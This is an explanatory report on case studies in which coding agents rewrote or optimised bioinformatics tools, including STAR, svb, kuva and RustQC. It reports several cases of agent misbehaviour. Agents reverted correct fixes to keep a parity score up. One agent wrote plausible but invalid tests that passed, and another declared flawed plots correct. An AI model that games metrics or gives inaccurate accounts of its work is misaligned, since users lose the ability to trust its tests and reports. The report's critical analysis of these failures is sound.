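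None of the edits changed the basic method of simulation. They removed small costs that the program paid millions of times:

- **Buffered writes.** The old code wrote its output in many small pieces, mostly with fprintf, a C function that has to interpret a formatting pattern each time it runs. The new code assembles the text in memory and writes it out in larger blocks.
- **Copying with memcpy.** The old code copied DNA sequences one letter at a time. The standard C function memcpy copies a whole block of memory at once, and processors can do this many letters at a time.
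- **A fast path for error-free reads.** To add errors to a read, the program has to decide where they go and edit the sequence. If a read has no errors, the new code skips the editing and copies the sequence straight from the genome.

How much the fast path helps depends on the reads. Ho's benchmarks used reads with an average length of 15,000 letters and an average error rate of 1%, or about 150 errors per read. If every letter had the same 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of a perfect read would be 0.99^15,000, which is practically zero. The fast path can therefore only help if some reads are much more accurate than the average. Ho writes that each edit improved the speed when benchmarked separately, so the accuracy of the simulated reads presumably varied enough for the fast path to help.

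The new version's output was byte-identical to the old version's. This can be required of a program that places errors at random because computers generate "random" numbers by a fixed calculation from a starting value, the seed. With the same seed, a correct new version makes the same random choices in the same order and writes the same file. The comparison is very sensitive. For example, the agent removed repeated divisions from the loop that adds errors. If a rounding difference like those in MHCflurry had changed even one random choice, the files would not have matched.

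Checking whether two files are the same takes no human judgment, whereas Shringarpure had to decide what counts as a good assembly and choose a measure for it. Because the agent could make the comparison itself, Ho did almost nothing after the first prompt, which makes HI.SIM the exception among the eight case studies. The agent wrote the benchmarks and the automatic checks. It also tried ideas that it did not adopt, including different compiler settings and another random-number generator.

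The weak point is the choice of inputs, which the agent also made. As with MHCflurry's 315 combinations, matching results on the tested inputs are little evidence of a match on unusual ones. The four benchmark workloads used two synthetic genomes and the genomes of a gut bacterium and baker's yeast. The yeast genome was the largest, at about 12 million letters, and all four workloads used the same artificial model of read lengths and errors. Ho did not report a test on a human genome or with a model learned from real reads. Hifiasm's gain was smaller on human data, so the 31% may not hold in those cases either.

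The reported figure also gives more weight to long workloads, because Ho added up the median runtimes of all four before comparing them. Judging by genome size and coverage, the yeast workload generates almost half of all the simulated letters and the smallest workload only about 4%. A slowdown in the smallest workload would hardly affect the total.

AgentPedia lists the HI.SIM optimization as a public commit. The program's repository belongs to Gene Myers, who also contributed to the case study. Ho thinks bolder changes to the algorithm might have made HI.SIM even faster, but points out that projects accept small edits most easily, especially from someone other than the original author.

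## Rewriting the STAR aligner in Rust

The STAR project kept none of the original code, whereas in hifiasm and HI.SIM the agents changed small parts of existing programs. James Ferguson wrote a new aligner, rustar-aligner, in Rust with Claude Code, and seven others contributed to parts such as the index and the testing. It accepts the same commands as STAR and reads the same index files, and the team wanted it to produce the same alignments. According to the project description in Ecosyste.ms' *rustar-aligner* (2026), Claude Code wrote most of the code, while the maintainer gave technical direction, decided on the architecture and validated the results.

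### How STAR aligns RNA reads

Cells cut pieces called introns out of RNA and join the remaining pieces, called exons, at splice junctions. A read that crosses a splice junction matches two separate stretches of the genome. Human introns are often thousands of letters long, so an aligner cannot treat them as ordinary small gaps.

STAR needs a fast way to find where a piece of a read occurs in the genome, and it uses a suffix array. A suffix is the text from some position to the very end, as *Acceleration of short and long DNA read mapping* defines it in describing another aligner built on the same structure. The suffix array lists the starting positions of all suffixes in alphabetical order. For a tiny genome, GATTACA, it looks like this:

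| Suffix, in alphabetical order | Starting position |
|---|---|
| A | 7 |
| ACA | 5 |
| ATTACA | 2 |
| CA | 6 |
| GATTACA | 1 |
| TACA | 4 |
| TTACA | 3 |

To find TA, a program looks at the middle entry, CA. TA comes after CA alphabetically, so the program can ignore the upper half of the list. The middle of what remains is TACA, which begins with TA, so the match is at position 4. The human genome has about 6 billion suffixes if you count both strands of the DNA, but the program can search them all by halving the list 33 times. Suffixes with the same beginning are next to each other in the list, so the program finds every copy of a repeated sequence together. The drawback is the size of the index, which is about 30 gigabytes for the human genome.

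STAR starts at the first letter of a read and looks for the longest piece that matches the genome exactly, called a seed. Where the match ends, STAR starts a new search with the rest of the read. Suppose one exon ends in TTGCA, the intron after it begins with GTAAG, and the next exon begins with CCATG. A read across the junction is TTGCACCATG. Its first five letters match the end of the first exon, but its sixth is C, where the intron has G. The first seed therefore ends at the junction, and the next search finds CCATG at the start of the second exon. Real seeds are much longer. Searching this way lets STAR discover junctions without a list of known ones, as *Benchmarking RNA-Seq Aligners at Base-Level and Junction Base-Level Resolution* points out.

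STAR then gathers seeds that lie reasonably close together and stitches them into a complete alignment. *Aligning the Aligners* describes how STAR scores each combination, with penalties for mismatches, insertions and deletions, and chooses the one with the highest score. The *STAR(1) ultrafast universal RNA-seq aligner* manual page gives a speed of 550 million pairs of human reads per hour on a 12-core server.

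Sometimes a read aligns about equally well to several places, usually because it comes from a repeated sequence. STAR records how many places it found and marks one as the primary alignment. It also lowers the mapping quality, from 255 for a read with one place to 3 for two places and 0 for five or more.

### Why an unmaintained aligner mattered

STAR is the default aligner in nf-core's rnaseq pipeline, a ready-made chain of programs that turns RNA reads into gene counts. Thousands of research groups and companies run it. But the latest version listed in STAR's *CHANGES.md* (2024), 2.7.11b, dates from January 2024, and Ferguson and co-authors write that active development and maintenance "seem to have ceased". In October 2026, the University of Sheffield's *STAR* guide still had users of its computing cluster load that version.

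An unmaintained program can work well for years. The trouble comes when somebody finds a serious bug or wants to run it on a new kind of computer. Dobin (2024), in *STAR 2.7.11b*, the web page of STAR's original author, lists an x86-64 processor with Linux or Mac OS X as a requirement. The Rust project automatically tests its code on ARM processors and on Windows as well, according to scverse's *Installation* page. (scverse is the community that now looks after rustar-aligner.)

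STAR has more than 20,000 lines of C and C++, and the team considered a manual rewrite impractical. They also decided against c2rust, a tool that automatically translates C into Rust, because the two languages differ in ways that require deliberate design decisions to produce maintainable code. The team therefore chose the architecture, libraries and testing method, and the agent wrote and revised the code.

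The team also decided that the new aligner had to match STAR's results closely, not just be about as good. A laboratory that has processed hundreds of samples with STAR cannot easily switch aligners in the middle of a study. If the new program places reads differently, a difference between two samples may come from the aligner instead of the biology. Matching STAR closely was also the quickest way to win users' trust, and improvements could come later.

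### Stuck near 90% parity

The agents reached about 90% parity with STAR and then stalled. Ferguson and co-authors explain that the remaining differences came from several layers of bugs, so fixing any one of them made the test results worse. The agents saw the worse results and undid their fixes.

A made-up example shows how a correct fix can lower parity. Suppose STAR rejects every alignment that scores below 98. The Rust version scores every alignment 3 points too high and rejects everything below 101, so its two mistakes cancel out and both programs keep the same reads. If the agent corrects the scores but not the threshold, the Rust version loses every read that STAR scores at 98, 99 or 100. Parity falls, although the code has become more like STAR's. An agent that judges each change by its effect on parity will restore the scoring mistake.

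STAR's design makes such combinations likely. The seeds determine which groups STAR tries to stitch, the stitching determines the scores, and the scores determine which alignments STAR keeps, so an error in an early step changes the input to every later one. Ferguson and co-authors observe that agents tend to break a tightly connected algorithm like this into separate pieces and then cannot recover the accuracy of the whole.

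### Following single reads through both programs

The breakthrough came when the team let the agent edit STAR's source code as well as its own Rust code. The agent added debug output to both programs to trace what happened to a particular read at each step. It could then look for the first step where the two traces differed. This helped it locate the fault, because a parity score of 90% shows that something is wrong but not where.

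rustar-aligner's *CLAUDE.md*, which holds the project's notes to its agent, records several bugs that each showed up in a single read. In one case, STAR aligned the first 121 letters of a yeast read to chromosome XV, placed the next 13 letters 607,028 letters further along, and left the last 16 unaligned. The Rust version missed this alignment because it did not allow introns longer than 589,824 letters. It calculated that limit because the maximum length was set to 0, but in the corresponding part of STAR's code, 0 means no limit.

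Yeast introns are rarely longer than about a thousand letters, so STAR's alignment is almost certainly wrong. The agent was still right to reproduce it, because the rewrite was meant to be faithful. Doing so also removed a risk for human data, since a few human introns are longer than the mistaken limit.

Another bug affected a read from the ribosomal RNA genes, which occur in many similar copies. STAR found nine places where the read aligned, but the Rust version found only three because it stopped searching after 10,000 steps. Raising the limit to 100,000 fixed the problem. This one read had caused all the remaining differences in mapping quality and in the number of places found in the paired-end test.

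Some errors were very hard to spot in the code. In one, the agent had written "greater than or equal to" (>=) where STAR has "greater than" (>). The case study does not specify which comparison this was, but suppose a program keeps the best alignment it has found so far and replaces it when it finds a better one. With >= instead of >, the program would also replace it when it finds an equally good one. The two versions would differ only when there is a tie, so most reads would not reveal the mistake.

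The agent also repeatedly based decisions about the algorithm on parts of STAR that were not in use. In C++, the compiler includes code in an #ifdef block only if a particular option is switched on. STAR has such blocks for long reads, which an ordinary short-read build leaves out even though they remain in the source file. Tracing largely solved this problem too. When the agent edited an inactive block, STAR's output stayed the same, so the agent had to look elsewhere for the code that was running.

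### A rule to keep correct changes

Tracing could show the agent which change was correct, but the agent might still undo that change when the score fell. The team therefore added a rule to rustar-aligner's CLAUDE.md, which holds Claude Code's standing instructions for the project. The rule forbids the agent from reverting any change that brings the code closer to STAR, even if test results temporarily get worse. When they do, the instructions tell the agent to ask, "What else does STAR do that we don't?"

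In the made-up example, the agent would keep the corrected scores, check what STAR does with them next, and find the wrong threshold. Parity would fall and then recover. Ferguson and co-authors consider accepting such regressions essential to getting beyond 99.8%, but they persistently struggled to keep the agent from going back.

The rule is risky without the tracing. A falling test score is normally a sign of a mistake, but the agent had instructions to continue anyway. If it wrongly believed that a change matched STAR, for instance because it had copied an inactive block, it would keep the error. The instructions reduce this risk by telling the agent to consult STAR's source code. They also forbid it from committing changes itself, which leaves the user to review and test them first.

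The rule also led to corrections that weren't needed to pass any test. STAR discards duplicate and low-scoring alignments before it applies its quality filters, but the Rust version had applied the filters first. Changing the order had no effect on the benchmark, but for an unusual read, the old order might remove the best alignment and leave a worse one in its place.

### What the parity figures count

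The team measured parity on 10,000 yeast RNA reads, each 150 letters long, or 10,000 pairs in the paired-end test. Both programs used the same index and settings. The team compared the position, CIGAR string, mapping quality, number of places found, and a flag that shows whether the two reads of a pair fit together properly. A CIGAR string is a short code for how a read lines up with the genome. For example, 121M607028N13M16S describes the read with the enormous intron.

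| Test | Matching | Compared | Parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-end, position only | 8,613 | 8,926 | 96.5% |
| Single-end, without ties | 8,611 | 8,627 | 99.815% |
| Paired-end, without ties | 16,284 | 16,306 | 99.865% |

The single-end figure rises from 96.5% to 99.815% because the project excludes ties. Of the 313 reads that the two programs placed differently, 299 had several equally good places. Both programs found the same places for these reads but chose different ones as the primary alignment. scverse's *STAR compatibility* page, as of May 2026, leaves out these 299, which reduces the total from 8,926 reads to 8,627. Sixteen of the remaining reads still differ, and the page explains only one of them. That read has an extra letter in a long run of identical letters. The two programs put the extra letter eight positions apart, with the same score, and there is no way to tell which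 is right.

Leaving out ties is reasonable for testing whether the new program matches reads to the genome as STAR does, but less helpful to somebody who needs the same output file. In the paired-end test, the project also used a looser definition of a tie. It counted a difference as a tie if the two programs chose different copies of a repeat but reported the same mapping quality and number of mapping locations. Those numbers could agree even if the programs had found different sets of locations. The project excluded 475 paired-end differences under this definition, leaving 22.

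Ferguson and co-authors describe the choice between equally good places as legitimately random, so they take the accuracy with these ties excluded as the real upper limit. In November 2026, scverse's *Migrating from STAR* guide cast doubt on this. It stated that STAR uses no random numbers for this choice by default, and that rustar-aligner now makes the same choice. If the yeast test used the default setting, most of the 299 ties were differences that the project could remove, and later probably did. The guide gives no new raw figure, but it should now be well above 96.5%.

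The paired-end figure has a mistake. scverse prints 99.883% next to the fraction 16,284 out of 16,306, but that fraction is 99.865%. The project's score history on the same page shows parity of 99.865% after one fix and 99.883% after the next, so somebody probably updated the percentage and forgot the fraction. The discrepancy is small, since 99.883% would mean about 19 differences instead of 22, but Li and colleagues repeat the percentage and the November guide still has both numbers.

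Two smaller claims also need correcting. According to the case study, neither program aligned a read that the other did not. This is true of the single-end test, but for the paired-end test, rustar-aligner's own notes list one read that only STAR aligned and one that only the Rust version aligned. The case study also describes a suffix array "with 10,862 entries" that is byte-identical to STAR's. A suffix array has an entry for every position on both strands of the genome, so yeast, with about 12 million letters, needs about 24 million entries. The documentation gives 10,862 as the number of entries that used to differ from STAR's. The yeast arrays matched completely after the agent copied how STAR orders suffixes that it treats as equal. Users can therefore keep the indexes they have already built.

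For four paired-end alignments, the team chose not to match STAR. In one, the Rust version found a perfect match for the read on chromosome VIII, while STAR had placed it on chromosome VII with six mismatches. scverse calls these differences improvements and refuses to make the alignments worse to match STAR. Most users would agree, but the project had matched STAR elsewhere, reproducing a 607,028-base intron in yeast because STAR reported one.

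### What 10,000 yeast reads can show

Yeast has a small genome, so a full comparison takes little time, but it is a poor test of handling splicing, which sets RNA aligners apart from other aligners. Yeast has about 6,000 genes and only about 300 introns, most of them a few hundred letters long. Most human genes have several introns, and a read can cross more than one junction. The human genome is also far longer, and repeats make up about half of it, so seeds have many more chances to match the wrong place.

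The number of reads is also small. An error that affects one read in 10,000 has a 37% chance of not appearing in a sample of 10,000 reads (0.9999^10,000). The same error would affect about 18,600 of the 186 million human reads in the RustQC case study.

The project also used the yeast dataset for debugging, tracing individual reads and fixing the bugs they revealed, before reporting parity on the same dataset. Shringarpure used held-out data to guard against overfitting in hifiasm, and a fresh set of yeast reads would have served the same purpose for rustar-aligner. The agent's instructions list further tests on human chromosome 22 and then the full human genome, but the published parity figures all come from yeast.

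### What the pipeline trial exposed

The team then ran rustar-aligner inside nf-core/rnaseq, where other programs use its output. The pipeline's tests revealed three faults:

- **Wrong counters.** STAR's log sorts the reads it could not align by reason, such as being too short. The Rust version put some of them in the wrong category.
- **Inflated quality scores.** A file of raw reads stores the quality of each letter as a text character, whose code is the quality plus 33. A BAM file stores the plain number. The Rust version's numbers were 33 too high, which doubled the reported average quality.
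- **Missing information about pairs.** STAR can also report where reads lie on each gene's RNA molecules, and the pipeline gives this to Salmon, a program that estimates how active the genes are. The Rust version left out the fields that connect a read with its partner, and Salmon's estimates got worse.

If adding 33 doubled the average quality, the true average was about 33 and the reported one about 66. On the standard scale, 33 means a letter has about a 1 in 2,000 chance of being wrong, and 66 means about 1 in 4 million. A reader of the quality report would have believed the sequencing was about 2,000 times as accurate as it was.

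The missing fields are more serious, since most users of the pipeline want to know about gene activity. Salmon still ran to the end, so a researcher without STAR's results for comparison might not have noticed the problem.

A version with 100% parity could have had all three faults, because none of them affects the five fields that the parity score compares. The quality scores are in a different column of the BAM file, the counters are in the log, and the pair information was missing from a separate file. In May, scverse's *rustar-aligner* home page described the 16,284 matching reads as "byte-for-byte identical to STAR", but the test had only established that five fields agreed.

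The trial was a better test of whether users can replace STAR, because it examined the output at the point where other programs depend on it. The comparison with STAR is still necessary because gene counts add up many reads, so a few hundred misplaced reads could go unnoticed in the totals.

### Speed, releases and missing features

The team hoped that the Rust version would also be faster and more efficient. In May 2026, scverse's *Performance* page claimed only that the program, running on one processor core, was comparable to STAR on the yeast benchmark, and it gave no timings. It added that there is no fundamental reason for either program to be faster, because both use the same core algorithms. Changing the language does not reduce the number of seeds to look up or alignments to score, and STAR's C++ was already fast compiled code.

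The one clear gain came from caps-sa, a new algorithm for building the suffix array that Rob Patro of the University of Maryland contributed. Its memory use depends on the size of the genome's text instead of the much larger finished array. For a human index covering both strands, the case study reports that caps-sa cut memory use by a factor of three and building time by "a considerable fraction", but gives no number for the latter. The finished index is still byte-identical. Laboratories build an index once and use it for many samples, and alignment is no faster, so the change mostly helps people who lack a computer with enough memory.

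scverse's *Changelog* still listed the program as unreleased in the middle of May 2026. By June, version 0.1.0 was available from crates.io, the public archive for Rust packages, and as a Docker image, which packs a program together with everything it needs to run. Matching STAR was the goal only up to that first release. scverse's *Contributing* page invites developers to add features and to depart from STAR's behaviour afterwards, so users who need identical results will have to check each new version.

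scverse's migration guide from November still presents the 10,000 yeast reads as its measure of parity, with the numbers from May. It advises users to run both programs on a sample of their own data before they switch, which is sensible advice for anyone working with human RNA. The Rust version also lacks some of STAR's less common settings. If a user asks for one of these, the program stops at the start with an error and does not silently ignore the request.

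The largest missing part is STARsolo, which measures gene activity separately in each of thousands of cells. Kaminow, Yunusov and Dobin (2021) report that it can reproduce the results of CellRanger, then the most widely used program for the job, in much less time. STARsolo's absence is awkward for scverse, which focuses mainly on single-cell analysis. The case study credits Ian Driver, an independent researcher, with "rustar-solo", so work on a replacement had probably begun by July 2026. In November the migration guide still listed single-cell support as deferred.

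## A compression library and a plotting library written with agents

James Ferguson also used Claude Code on two new libraries, svb and kuva. svb compresses the raw signal from nanopore sequencing machines. It has to read and write the same formats as existing tools, so Ferguson could check its output against theirs. kuva draws scientific plots, and a new plot has no earlier version to match.

### Compressing a nanopore signal

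A nanopore machine passes a strand of DNA or RNA through a tiny hole and measures the electric current thousands of times per second. The current depends on which bases are in the hole, so a program can use it to work out the sequence. The raw signal takes up a lot of space, and *A new compression strategy to reduce the size of nanopore sequencing data* lists large data volumes among the field's major challenges. Any tool that uses the signal has to decompress it first, for millions of reads per sequencing run.

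Each measurement is a 16-bit integer, which takes up two bytes. The documentation for *slow5lib 0.1.0*, Ferguson's library for reading one type of nanopore file, has a sample signal of five measurements. Compression takes three steps:

| Step | Result for the five measurements |
|---|---|
| Original signal | 512, 515, 510, 518, 511 |
| Delta | 512, 3, −5, 8, −7 |
| Zigzag | 1024, 6, 9, 16, 13 |
| StreamVByte | 2, 1, 1, 1 and 1 bytes |

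Delta replaces each value with its difference from the one before. The differences are small because the current usually changes little between measurements. But as a 16-bit integer, −5 has the same bits as 65,531, so it needs both bytes. Zigzag solves this by turning 0, −1, 1, −2, 2 into 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, so small negative numbers become small positive ones. StreamVByte then stores values up to 255 in one byte and larger ones in two, and records each value's length with one bit in a separate list.

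The example shrinks from 10 bytes to 7, including one byte for the list of lengths. In a long signal with small changes, nearly every measurement takes 9 bits instead of 16, a reduction of about 44%. The general-purpose compressor zstd usually shrinks the result further.

Storing the lengths separately from the data makes decoding fast, because the processor can look up several lengths together and unpack four to eight values with a single instruction. SIMD instructions like this one, which handle several values at once, differ between types of processor, and programming with them by hand is slow and error-prone.

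### Getting past the serial step

Decoding reverses the three steps. The processor can unpack many values at once and undo their zigzag encoding, since these steps handle each value independently. Undoing the differences is serial because each value depends on the one before it: 512 + 3 gives 515, 515 − 5 gives 510, and 510 + 8 gives 518. SIMD can speed up the additions within a small block, but each block still needs the last value of the previous one, a dependency programmers call a carry chain.

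The library's documentation page, *svb 0.3.0*, lists how fast each step runs on a laptop. StreamVByte decodes 4.51 gigabytes per second (GB/s), zigzag 14.83 and delta 3.75. At those speeds, a gigabyte should take about 0.22, 0.07 and 0.27 seconds, or 0.56 seconds in total if the steps run one after another. That is 1.8 GB/s, and the measured speed was 1.88 GB/s.

The agent stated with certainty that the code could not go any faster. After many failed attempts, Ferguson noticed that StreamVByte and zigzag together take about as long as delta alone. A modern processor can work on an independent instruction while an earlier one waits for its input, so it can unpack the next values during the waits in the carry chain. Ferguson combined the three steps into one "fused" pass, which also avoids writing intermediate results to memory and reading them back.

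According to Ferguson's case study in the report by Li and colleagues, fused decoding reached 3.68 GB/s, 1.52 times the speed of three separate passes. This was 99% of the speed of the delta step alone, so the other two steps added almost no time.

Ferguson then changed the format to increase the speed further. The new version, VBZ2, adds a six-byte header that lets a decoder start on the second half of the signal without finishing the first. In the example, a decoder that already knows the third value is 510 can calculate the fourth and fifth while it works out the first three. A single processor core can then work on one chain while it waits on the other. This raised the speed to 5.62 GB/s. A further version, VBZK, splits the signal into more pieces so that several cores can share the work. Ferguson describes its speedup as nearly proportional to the number of cores, but the case study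 gives no timings.

Fused decoding works on existing files, but the two-chain method only helps with files written in the new format, which other nanopore software would need updates to read.

### What the speeds measure

The gain from the second chain also depends heavily on the computer. Ferguson ran the case study's benchmarks on GitHub's servers, and the laptop results are quite different:

| Decoding method | GitHub server | Laptop |
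|---|---|---|
| Three separate passes | about 2.4 GB/s | 1.88 GB/s |
| Fused, one chain | 3.68 GB/s | 2.77 GB/s |
| Fused, two chains | 5.62 GB/s | 3.00 GB/s |

Fusing the steps made decoding about 1.5 times as fast on both machines. Adding the second chain increased the speed by another 53% on the server but only 8% on the laptop. The processors probably account for much of this difference, though the two sets of benchmarks may also have used different versions of svb. The library now marks its separate two-chain functions as deprecated and keeps VBZK.

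The headline figure, 1.7 to 2.9 times faster, compares svb with streamvbyte64, the most used Rust library for StreamVByte, on 32-bit and 64-bit integers. Svb decoded 32-bit integers at 14.1 GB/s and streamvbyte64 at 4.89 GB/s. On the laptop, svb was 1.4 to 2.7 times faster. But streamvbyte64 has no 16-bit version, so the comparison leaves out the 16-bit codec that the sequencer manufacturer Oxford Nanopore uses in its POD5 files.

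*svb 0.3.0* reports a more relevant result for nanopore users. On real reads, svb handled ex-zd, a newer compression method for nanopore signals, 2.6 to 5.1 times as fast as the C code it was modelled on. The decoding speeds in the table above exclude the zstd step, which has to finish before the other steps can begin, so the speedup for a program that opens a whole file will be smaller.

### Tests that passed and proved nothing

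Ferguson found the way past the limit, and the agent sped up the search. Writing and testing a new SIMD version with the agent took about an hour, so Ferguson could keep trying after many versions turned out to be slow. Once the code worked with AVX2, a set of SIMD instructions for Intel and AMD processors, the agent easily translated it for older processors and for ARM chips.

The agent also handled the new decoding methods well once Ferguson had specified them. It had more trouble with the standard parts of the library, repeatedly writing simplified methods that gave wrong results. It also wrote invalid tests that looked plausible and passed, which made them harder to spot than the empty tests in MHCflurry's failed port. The tests did not reveal the faulty methods in svb, which Ferguson caught by reading the code after every iteration.

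Ferguson does not describe the invalid tests, but it is easy to write one for a compression library. Suppose a test compresses some numbers, decompresses them and checks that they are unchanged. If the agent had reversed the signs in both the zigzag encoder and decoder, storing 3 as 5 instead of 6, the errors would cancel and the test would pass. A program with a correct decoder would read the 5 as −3 and reconstruct the signal upside down.

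Comparing results with data from another program exposes this kind of mistake. svb's tests exchange data with streamvbyte64 in both directions and check the results against fixed POD5 and SLOW5 files. Later versions also use real nanopore signals to compare svb's output byte for byte with the established C library's. Reading the code can still reveal a shortcut that the test data would not expose, and it is practical when one person knows a small library well.

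### kuva and its 900 plots

kuva addresses the dependency problem that troubled cyvcf2 and MHCflurry. Analysis pipelines often need to draw plots, and the usual tools bring in a large collection of Python or R packages. kuva is a Rust library with few dependencies and a command-line program. It covers ordinary charts as well as types common in genomics, such as Manhattan plots, which show how strongly variants across the genome are associated with a trait.

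Ferguson designed the library and wrote the first 11 plot types by hand, starting with three blue circles on a blank canvas. One of the 11 did not yet compile when the first Claude Code session began on 20 February 2026. In *kuva 0.1.4*, Ferguson writes that the agent helped add 14 more types in roughly a week, along with the command-line program, documentation and tests. The library had 60 types by *kuva 0.4.0*. The handwritten core gave the agent a pattern to follow, so the new types work much like the old ones.

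Ferguson says doing this alone would have taken much longer, though the difference was not measured. The work needed constant supervision. For example, kuva can draw plots in a text terminal using braille characters, and the agent tried several wrong ways of positioning the axis labels before one worked.

A test can check whether a plot has the right number of bars at the right heights, but a plot with correct numbers is useless if nobody can read its labels. Ferguson found that the agent would declare a plot correct when it had overlapping labels, a wrong axis, or a part that was upside down or rotated. This happened so often that Ferguson made every test produce a plot and looked at all of them before each release. By July 2026 there were more than 900 plots, which take two and a half hours to check at ten seconds each.

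The case study does not specify whether the agent looked at finished images or only at the code and the output files. kuva's main output format is SVG, a text format that lists shapes and their coordinates. An agent that reads only the text would have to work out from the coordinates and font sizes whether two labels overlap, which a person looking at the image would see at once.

Viewing a chart can help an agent find errors in the code that drew it. *OS-Helix* (2026) describes an agent that wrote code to add a chart of sales and costs to a spreadsheet, saw on screen that the costs were missing, and fixed the code. This example comes from a set of successful cases, so it doesn't show how often agents catch such mistakes.

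### Can newer models judge a plot?

Ferguson writes that no model can currently judge effectively whether a plot is readable. Ferguson used Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, and later tests suggest that the choice of model matters a great deal.

Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *ChartJudgeBench*, tested 26 models, including Sonnet 4.5. They took good charts, had Gemini 3 Pro add one flaw to each, and asked human experts to remove unclear cases. This left 1,003 pairs. A model saw each pair twice, in both orders, and had to choose the better chart both times, so random guessing would score 25%. Three of the seven kinds of flaw resemble Ferguson's complaints:

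| Flaw | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlapping or hidden text | 57.3% | 77.1% | 96.2% |
| Wrong axis scaling | 51.8% | 79.4% | 92.9% |
| Misplaced components | 40.3% | 82.5% | 90.9% |
| Average of all seven kinds | 53.6% | 79.7% | 95.0% |

Sonnet 4.5 was a weak judge even among models of its time. Gemini 3 Pro may have had an advantage because it created the flaws, but its score is still hard to reconcile with the claim that no model can judge plots.

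However, checking kuva's plots means deciding whether each chart is good enough, which is harder than choosing between two charts. Wu and colleagues also asked models to accept or reject single charts that were supposed to reproduce or edit an original. Sonnet 4.5 accepted 64% of the flawed edits. Gemini 3 Pro accepted 36% of the flawed edits and 42% of the flawed reproductions. If 45 of kuva's 900 plots were flawed, Gemini 3 Pro would approve 16 to 19 of them and reject about 40 to 55 good plots, based on its error rates in that test.

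Other studies disagree about how closely models match human opinion. In *VisJudge-Bench* (2025), GPT-5's quality ratings had a correlation of only 0.43 with those of human experts, where 1 would be perfect agreement. A model trained for the task reached 0.69. *From Charts to Code* (2025) reports a strong correlation between GPT-5-mini's scores and those of 20 students, but the model compared each chart with a correct original, which a new kuva plot does not have. A model can also often misjudge individual charts even when its scores correlate strongly with people's across many charts.

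Agents that can view and repair charts still miss many flaws. Liu, Kahirov and colleagues (2026, *VisAudit*) gave seven models 1,900 charts with one to three flaws each, along with the code, the data and a description of the intended chart. The best model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, fully repaired 47.4% of the charts. It repaired 68.0% when told what was wrong, so finding the flaws was a large part of the difficulty. The models also changed between 28% and 67% of the charts that were already correct. Most of the flaws were content errors, such as a wrong title or a missing legend, so the test covers readability less well than Wu and colleagues' test does.

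Neither benchmark included the strongest models available when it came out, and those may do considerably better. Some researchers already rely on models to judge whether charts are readable. *Do the Numbers Match the Plot?* (2026) used GPT-5.1 as the only judge and did not measure whether people agreed with it. A newer model could reasonably check kuva's plots first and point out likely faults, but given the published error rates, Ferguson would still have to look at the plots it approved.

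## Replacing fifteen RNA quality-control tools with RustQC

kuva's plots had no earlier version to match, whereas nearly every number that RustQC produces does. RustQC is a single Rust program that does the work of fifteen tools for checking the quality of RNA sequencing data. nf-core's rnaseq pipeline, in which the STAR team also tried out rustar-aligner, runs these tools after alignment. Most of them have been there since Philip Ewels wrote the pipeline in 2016. Ewels works at Seqera, the company behind Nextflow, which is the software that runs nf-core's pipelines.

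### What the tools check

RNA can decay before it reaches the sequencing machine. A sample may also contain so little RNA that the machine mostly reads copies of the same few molecules. The pipeline will still align and count such reads, so researchers look for these problems before they compare the activity of genes. Seqera's *RSeQC*, which documents eight of the fifteen tools, gives results for a human sample of about 186 million reads:

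| Question | Tool | Result for the sample |
|---|---|---|
| How many reads are duplicates? | bam_stat | 132.7 million of 201.6 million records |
| Do the reads come from genes? | read_distribution | 85% of the assigned segments lie in exons |
| Does splicing happen where expected? | junction_annotation | 99% of splicing events use known junctions |
| How far apart are the two reads of a pair? | inner_distance | 29 letters on average |
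| Which DNA strand do the reads represent? | infer_experiment | 92% fit the same orientation |
| Was the RNA intact? | TIN | Median score of 78 out of 100 |

The file has more records than reads because a read that aligns to several places gets a record for each.

A duplicate may be a second copy of a fragment the machine has already read, because laboratories copy the fragments before sequencing. But a very active gene also naturally yields many identical fragments, so the tool dupRadar compares each gene's share of duplicates with its activity. Many duplicates in a gene with low activity suggest that the laboratory started with too little RNA.

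TIN, the transcript integrity number, measures how evenly the reads cover an RNA molecule. The score is 100 if they cover four sampled positions equally, and 50 if they cover only two of the four, equally. Decayed RNA leaves such gaps. Seqera describes a median TIN above 70 as good and suggests considering whether to exclude a sample with a median below 50.

Among the other tools, preseq estimates how many new molecules deeper sequencing would find, and Qualimap shows how coverage varies along genes. Another program, MultiQC, gathers all the results into one report.

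### One pass through the file

The sample's BAM file is 10 GB. According to the case study in the report by Li and colleagues, the old tools together read and write nearly 2.5 TB to check it, about 250 times its size. Reading the file fifteen times would account for only 150 GB of that.

Some tools go through the data more than once. dupRadar runs featureCounts, a program that counts the reads on each gene, four times: with and without duplicates, and with and without reads that match several places. TIN handles each of the roughly 230,000 transcripts in the human annotation separately. Many transcripts overlap, so TIN probably reads the same stretches of the BAM file repeatedly. Tools also write intermediate files, such as a re-sorted copy of the BAM file for Qualimap. The case study does not break down the 2.5 TB by tool.

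Each old tool goes through all the reads on its own, while RustQC decompresses each read once and passes it to every analysis. Each analysis updates its own running totals and writes its results at the end. This design cut disk traffic to 0.1 TB.

RustQC also made a sorting step unnecessary. Qualimap requires reads sorted by name, which puts the two reads of a pair next to each other, and this sorting took over 12 minutes. RustQC works directly on the aligner's output, which is sorted by position.

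Finally, RustQC divides the chromosomes among several threads, which are parts of a program that run at the same time. On Amazon's cloud service, AWS, a run took 39 min 56 s with one thread and 18 min 42 s with eight, and using more than eight barely helped. Seqera's *Performance & Tuning* attributes this limit to chromosome 1, which makes up about 8% of the genome and must be processed by a single thread. That cannot be the full reason, because if chromosome 1 were 8% of the work, a speedup of about twelvefold would still be possible. RNA reads cluster on active genes, so the chromosomes' shares of the reads may be far more uneven than their lengths. The threads may also be competing for memory.

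Memory is certainly a problem on a laptop. Seqera timed RustQC on an Apple M1 Pro with different analyses switched on:

| Analyses switched on | Time |
|---|---|
| All fifteen | 10 min 37 s |
| TIN alone | 39 s |
| read_duplication alone | 1 min 35 s |
| The other thirteen | 2 min 22 s |

RustQC's single pass is a large improvement on the old tools, but it may not be the fastest arrangement. The last three rows add up to 4 min 36 s, so three separate passes would take less than half as long as one. In the single pass, TIN keeps over a gigabyte of data in memory alongside the data for the other analyses. The combined data no longer fits in the processor's cache, the small, fast memory next to its cores, so every analysis slows down.

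### A beta in a weekend

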